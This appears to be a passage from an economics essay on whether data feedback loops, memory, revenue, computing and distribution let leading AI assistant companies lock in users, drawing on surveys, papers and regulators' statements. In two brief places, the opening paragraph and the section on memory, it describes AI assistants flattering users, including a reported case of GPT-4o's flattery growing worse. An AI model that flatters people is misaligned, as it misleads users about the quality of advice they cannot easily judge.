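Both companies trained a model to do what users seemed to want. A programmer can often see at once whether a suggested line is the one she was about to write, though she may accept one with a hidden error. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave his job and start a business may not find out for years whether the advice was good. Pasquale's description of search as a service whose quality customers can't judge fits this kind of advice better than it fits most searches. When users can't judge quality, a data feedback loop could attract more use while the service got worse, as long as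 people enjoyed the flattery.

Learning from live behaviour has the strongest evidence of the four effects, at least for tasks where people can quickly recognise a good result. But that evidence is one company's account of its own product, Cursor, and it doesn't show that programmers moved to Cursor because the suggestions improved.

### What an assistant remembers

An AI assistant can help a user faster if it remembers that she rents her flat, dislikes long answers and has already replaced the tap's washer. This is within-user learning, and the effort of teaching a new assistant the same things is a switching cost.

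In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how quickly a service could learn someone's tastes. They used about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and choose the one they prefer, to build a statistical model of how much people value accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then used the model to predict which answers simulated users would choose.

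The baseline was a service that always used the one AI model with the highest average appeal. A service that picked whichever of ten models' answers the average person would like best would beat this baseline 54% of the time. If it also took the individual's tastes into account, it would beat the baseline 65% of the time, so most of the gain came from information about the individual.

The service could learn much of this quickly. The first ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between knowing nothing about a user's tastes and knowing them fully, and the next 30 closed another 29%. If real people are similar, the leader's advantage over a newcomer would shrink within a few dozen comparisons, although few people judge answers side by side that often. The calculation assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next, which the votes can't confirm.

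Fradkin and colleagues also turned each simulated user's tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for short answers. A single AI model that followed these instructions beat the baseline 68% of the time. Part of this gain may be illusory, because the instructions led the model to add links, and the calculation values even broken links. If links were worth nothing, the figure would be 61%.

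This result suggests that someone could easily switch to a rival assistant by pasting in four sentences about how she likes her answers. Switching is harder for Hagiu and Wright's thermostat owner, who can't easily transfer everything her old thermostat learned to a new one.

Facts about a person's life and work take longer to transfer. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, describes a man who keeps using Gemini for his hobbies because teaching another assistant about himself would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," he said. He could give another assistant that fact in a few words, but someone who has used an assistant on one project for a year would have far more to explain.

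Switching AI services is probably harder for companies. Hagiu asks how easily a company could move from a customised version of ChatGPT to one based on Claude. Records of its employees' conversations contain OpenAI's answers as well as the employees' questions, so a right to take those records to a competitor would also transfer some of OpenAI's work. For individuals, the GDPR's right to data portability may not cover what an assistant has inferred about them.

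Memory also doesn't always improve the service. OpenAI found that in some cases it had made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

### Revenue that pays for computing

More computing generally makes AI models better, but it is expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such costs had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the computing for a frontier model's final training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. A company with many paying customers should find that easier to afford.

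However, the number of people who use a service is a poor guide to the number who pay for it. In Zou's survey, 86% of people had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 32% of those users had a paid plan. Gemini had more than twice as many users as Claude, but 18% of Gemini's users had a paid plan, compared with 34% of Claude's. These figures imply that about 27% of everyone surveyed had a paid plan for ChatGPT, 14% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Some of these plans came from an employer or a school.

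Free users also cost AI companies more than they cost search engines, because each answer takes a good deal of computing. In late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. At those prices, additional use brought in little money for training the next model.

An entrant that can raise billions from investors doesn't need revenue from its own users to fund improvements. By November 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in March 2023 without any users, had one of the three highest-rated models 17 months later. Hagiu and Wright's traffic app similarly lost money in its first year because its owner expected profits later.

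Korinek and Vipra warn that investors may not keep funding AI developers' losses. Investors also paid for years of losses at many early internet platforms, because each investor hoped to back the company that would dominate. When the losses became too large, a few platforms survived and raised their profits. If the same happened in AI, the developers with the most revenue would have the best chance of surviving, and the revenue loop would matter much more than it has so far.

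### How ChatGPT entered, and how others caught up

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a huge store of data on searches and clicks, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT still reached 100 million users in two months. A language model mainly needed text, which OpenAI could copy from the web. Google had earlier copied links from the web in the same way, and AltaVista's search records could not replace them.

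A newcomer would now find it harder to collect training data from the web. Korinek and Vipra cite a study that found 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. A company that copied those sites before they blocked crawlers has an advantage over one that must pay for access. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* is more optimistic, because developers can buy training data or use free collections. A chatbot also needs a good search engine to ground its answers, which is why the EU made chatbots eligible for Google's search data.

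OpenAI's early lead in quality did not last either. At the end of 2023, its products and Microsoft's, which used the same models, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. If use had been the main source of quality, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead. Instead, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. In March 2024, Anthropic briefly led a popular ranking based on users' votes, and Google took first place that August. OpenAI regained the lead, but so narrowly that people would have preferred its model's answer to Google's in only about 55% of comparisons.

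The pattern has continued. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers' models have become more similar in overall performance but still have different strengths. This is good evidence that having the most users doesn't guarantee the best model, but weaker evidence that user data is worthless, because OpenAI might have fallen behind sooner without it.

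Customers can also now buy the level of ability that led the field in 2023 very cheaply. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that its price had fallen by a factor of about 1,000, so work that once cost $10 would now cost a cent. But many customers spent the savings on more capable models, and the average price paid per piece of text stayed about the same. A newcomer that can match only the models of two years ago therefore competes for the less demanding work.

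Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so any company with suitable computers can run the models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. Yet they handled less than 30% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many developers' models.

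The services sold with a model can protect a leading AI company even if it has learned nothing from its users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) discusses Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and argues that the companies most at risk are those that sell a similar model and little else. Published weights don't include a connection to a customer's databases, a promise that the service will keep running, or somebody to call when it fails.

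Distillation gives competitors a more direct way to catch up. A developer trains a smaller or weaker model to imitate a leading model's answers. Suppose OpenAI has learned from millions of conversations how to explain a tap repair clearly. A rival can ask ChatGPT for thousands of such explanations and train on them, without seeing any of the conversations. A company can similarly copy a button that its rival added after studying its customers, but it learns much less from a button than from a model's answers.

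Demirer and colleagues report that businesses use distilled models, but it is hard to know how much distillation has helped companies that trail the leader, since they have little reason to disclose it. Distillation also can't reproduce the information an assistant has about each user, and the leader can try to detect and block anyone who collects its answers in bulk.

### How firmly users are attached

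Zou's survey, the most detailed recent one of American consumers, asked which assistants people had used in the past month and which they relied on for most kinds of task. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many of each assistant's users make it their main one.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users who make it their main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
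| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |

ChatGPT leads Gemini by only eight percentage points in use but by 33 as people's main assistant. Four in five people had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. For coding, Claude was the main choice of 33% of people, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although few people used Claude for most things. A challenger can evidently win one kind of work without winning the whole market, much as Facebook began with one college.

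Experience with a challenger seems to matter here, as it did in the Bing experiment. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Some of this difference must reflect who chose to use Claude, because Zou's survey didn't assign people to an assistant at random, whereas Allcott and colleagues in effect randomized use of Bing with their payments.

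There is little evidence about actual switching between AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of technically skilled people, found that 14 respondents had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Participants typically used two or three assistants and are probably much quicker to switch than the average user.

Businesses also try several models, but this looks more common in surveys than in records of use. In a survey by Asoni and colleagues, 80% of organisations that used generative AI used more than one model, but the survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list and only 0.5% of recipients took part. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month, and that most firms with several gave over 90% of their work to one.

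The two results partly measure different things. An organisation may report using four models if four employees each prefer a different one, while the usage records count the text that a firm's software sends to AI models. The records of individual firms come from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which did not offer Claude at the time, so a firm that bought Claude elsewhere could look as if it used only OpenAI's models. The true amount of regular multi-homing probably lies between the two estimates.

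The lead changes quickly where switching is easy. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually kept its position for only a few months. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching simple, and it handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Even on OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took business mainly from older versions, which suggests that some customers are loyal to a developer.

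*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of the business of running AI models fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026. On the concentration index that Johnson and colleagues used for website suppliers, the market fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The paper calls the latest figure moderate, but under the merger guidelines that American authorities adopted in 2023, anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market has moved away from dominance by a single firm, but it is not close to being evenly divided among many.

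### Computing, distribution and defaults

If user data explains little of the leaders' strength, control over other inputs, such as chips, may explain more, because a new chatbot company can operate without ChatGPT's conversations but not without chips. Asoni and colleagues counted about 1,600 companies that make AI applications, 85 that develop general AI models, 30 that supply computing and only five that manufacture the chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024.

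*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that established technology companies can use their control of computing, data, models and distribution to choose which companies succeed. They can do this through partnerships, without a takeover. At the time of Korinek and Vipra's paper, for example, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive supplier of cloud computing, and was also developing rival models. Asoni and colleagues see benefits in such deals, because developers can get cheaper computing and suppliers face new competition when their partners build their own chips or data centres.

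Distribution may matter most on phones. According to *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), tipping and lock-in are more likely among the services people use than among the suppliers behind them, especially when a company builds an assistant into a phone's operating system. The EU's Android decision is aimed at this problem.

Zou's figures suggest that distribution brings in users more easily than it keeps them. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, and Microsoft built Copilot into its office software, but only 3% of Meta AI's users and 12% of Copilot's made it their main assistant. Gemini did much better, perhaps because people preferred its answers or could get to it more easily. In search, a default can keep people who would be nearly as happy with another service. A default may help an assistant less if its answers are noticeably worse, but defaults could become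 more powerful if assistants become more alike in quality.

Assistants that act for their users could also strengthen defaults. If an assistant books travel, pays bills and sends messages, switching to another one means giving a new company access to the user's accounts. What Pasquale calls functional sovereignty would then become a bigger concern, because airlines and shops would depend on the assistant to recommend them. The assistant's owner could have this power even if it learned nothing from users.

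Korinek and Vipra describe another source of strength, an "intelligence feedback loop." A developer with a better model than its competitors can use it to write code and do research, and so finish the next model sooner. The gap could grow until nobody else can catch up, unless further progress becomes difficult faster than the models improve. This loop resembles Pasquale's, but it depends on a company's own use of its models, so a developer could pull ahead even if it kept its best model private and had no customers.

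### How economists and authorities see the risk

Few economists who have studied these markets think they have already tipped. They disagree more about the future. Asoni and colleagues think the feedback loops that concerned authorities in search and social media are weak or missing in AI services, and that paid subscriptions let newcomers compete on price. They accept that this could change if services rely more on private data to personalise their answers. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, goes further, saying there is little evidence for data network effects in general. That understates the evidence from the search experiments, but it is close to the truth for chatbots.

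Hagiu also expects data to protect AI companies less than network effects protect a marketplace. A competitor can start from a published model, and few companies have unique customer data. In January 2024 he thought generative AI would probably disrupt some existing monopolies, and named Google search as an example. But he expected the strongest companies to combine learning from data with ordinary network effects. OpenAI had just opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT. If more users attracted more developers to such a store, it could create the indirect network effect that a chatbot alone lacks.

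Korinek and Vipra take the danger of tipping more seriously, mainly because training costs so much and people rarely switch services. They point out that a flat monthly fee discourages people from paying for two assistants, and suggest services that bundle several for one price. They also discuss data sharing, common technical standards, and rules to keep companies from combining data across their services. To weaken the intelligence feedback loop, they suggest giving outsiders quick access to leading developers' best tools and requiring developers to publish research results, though both could make dangerous abilities easier to obtain.

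Competition authorities have worried more about who controls the inputs to AI than about users' conversations with AI services. In July 2024 the American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement on concentrated control of inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships between firms. Britain's authority had identified similar risks earlier that year. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* concluded that it was too early to say how competition in generative AI would develop, but that links between companies at different stages of production needed attention.

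These concerns need different remedies from those in the search cases. An order to share conversations would expose extremely private material, and nobody has shown that it would help a rival much. A new assistant would probably gain more from affordable computing, equal access to phones, and a simple way for people to transfer their instructions and history.
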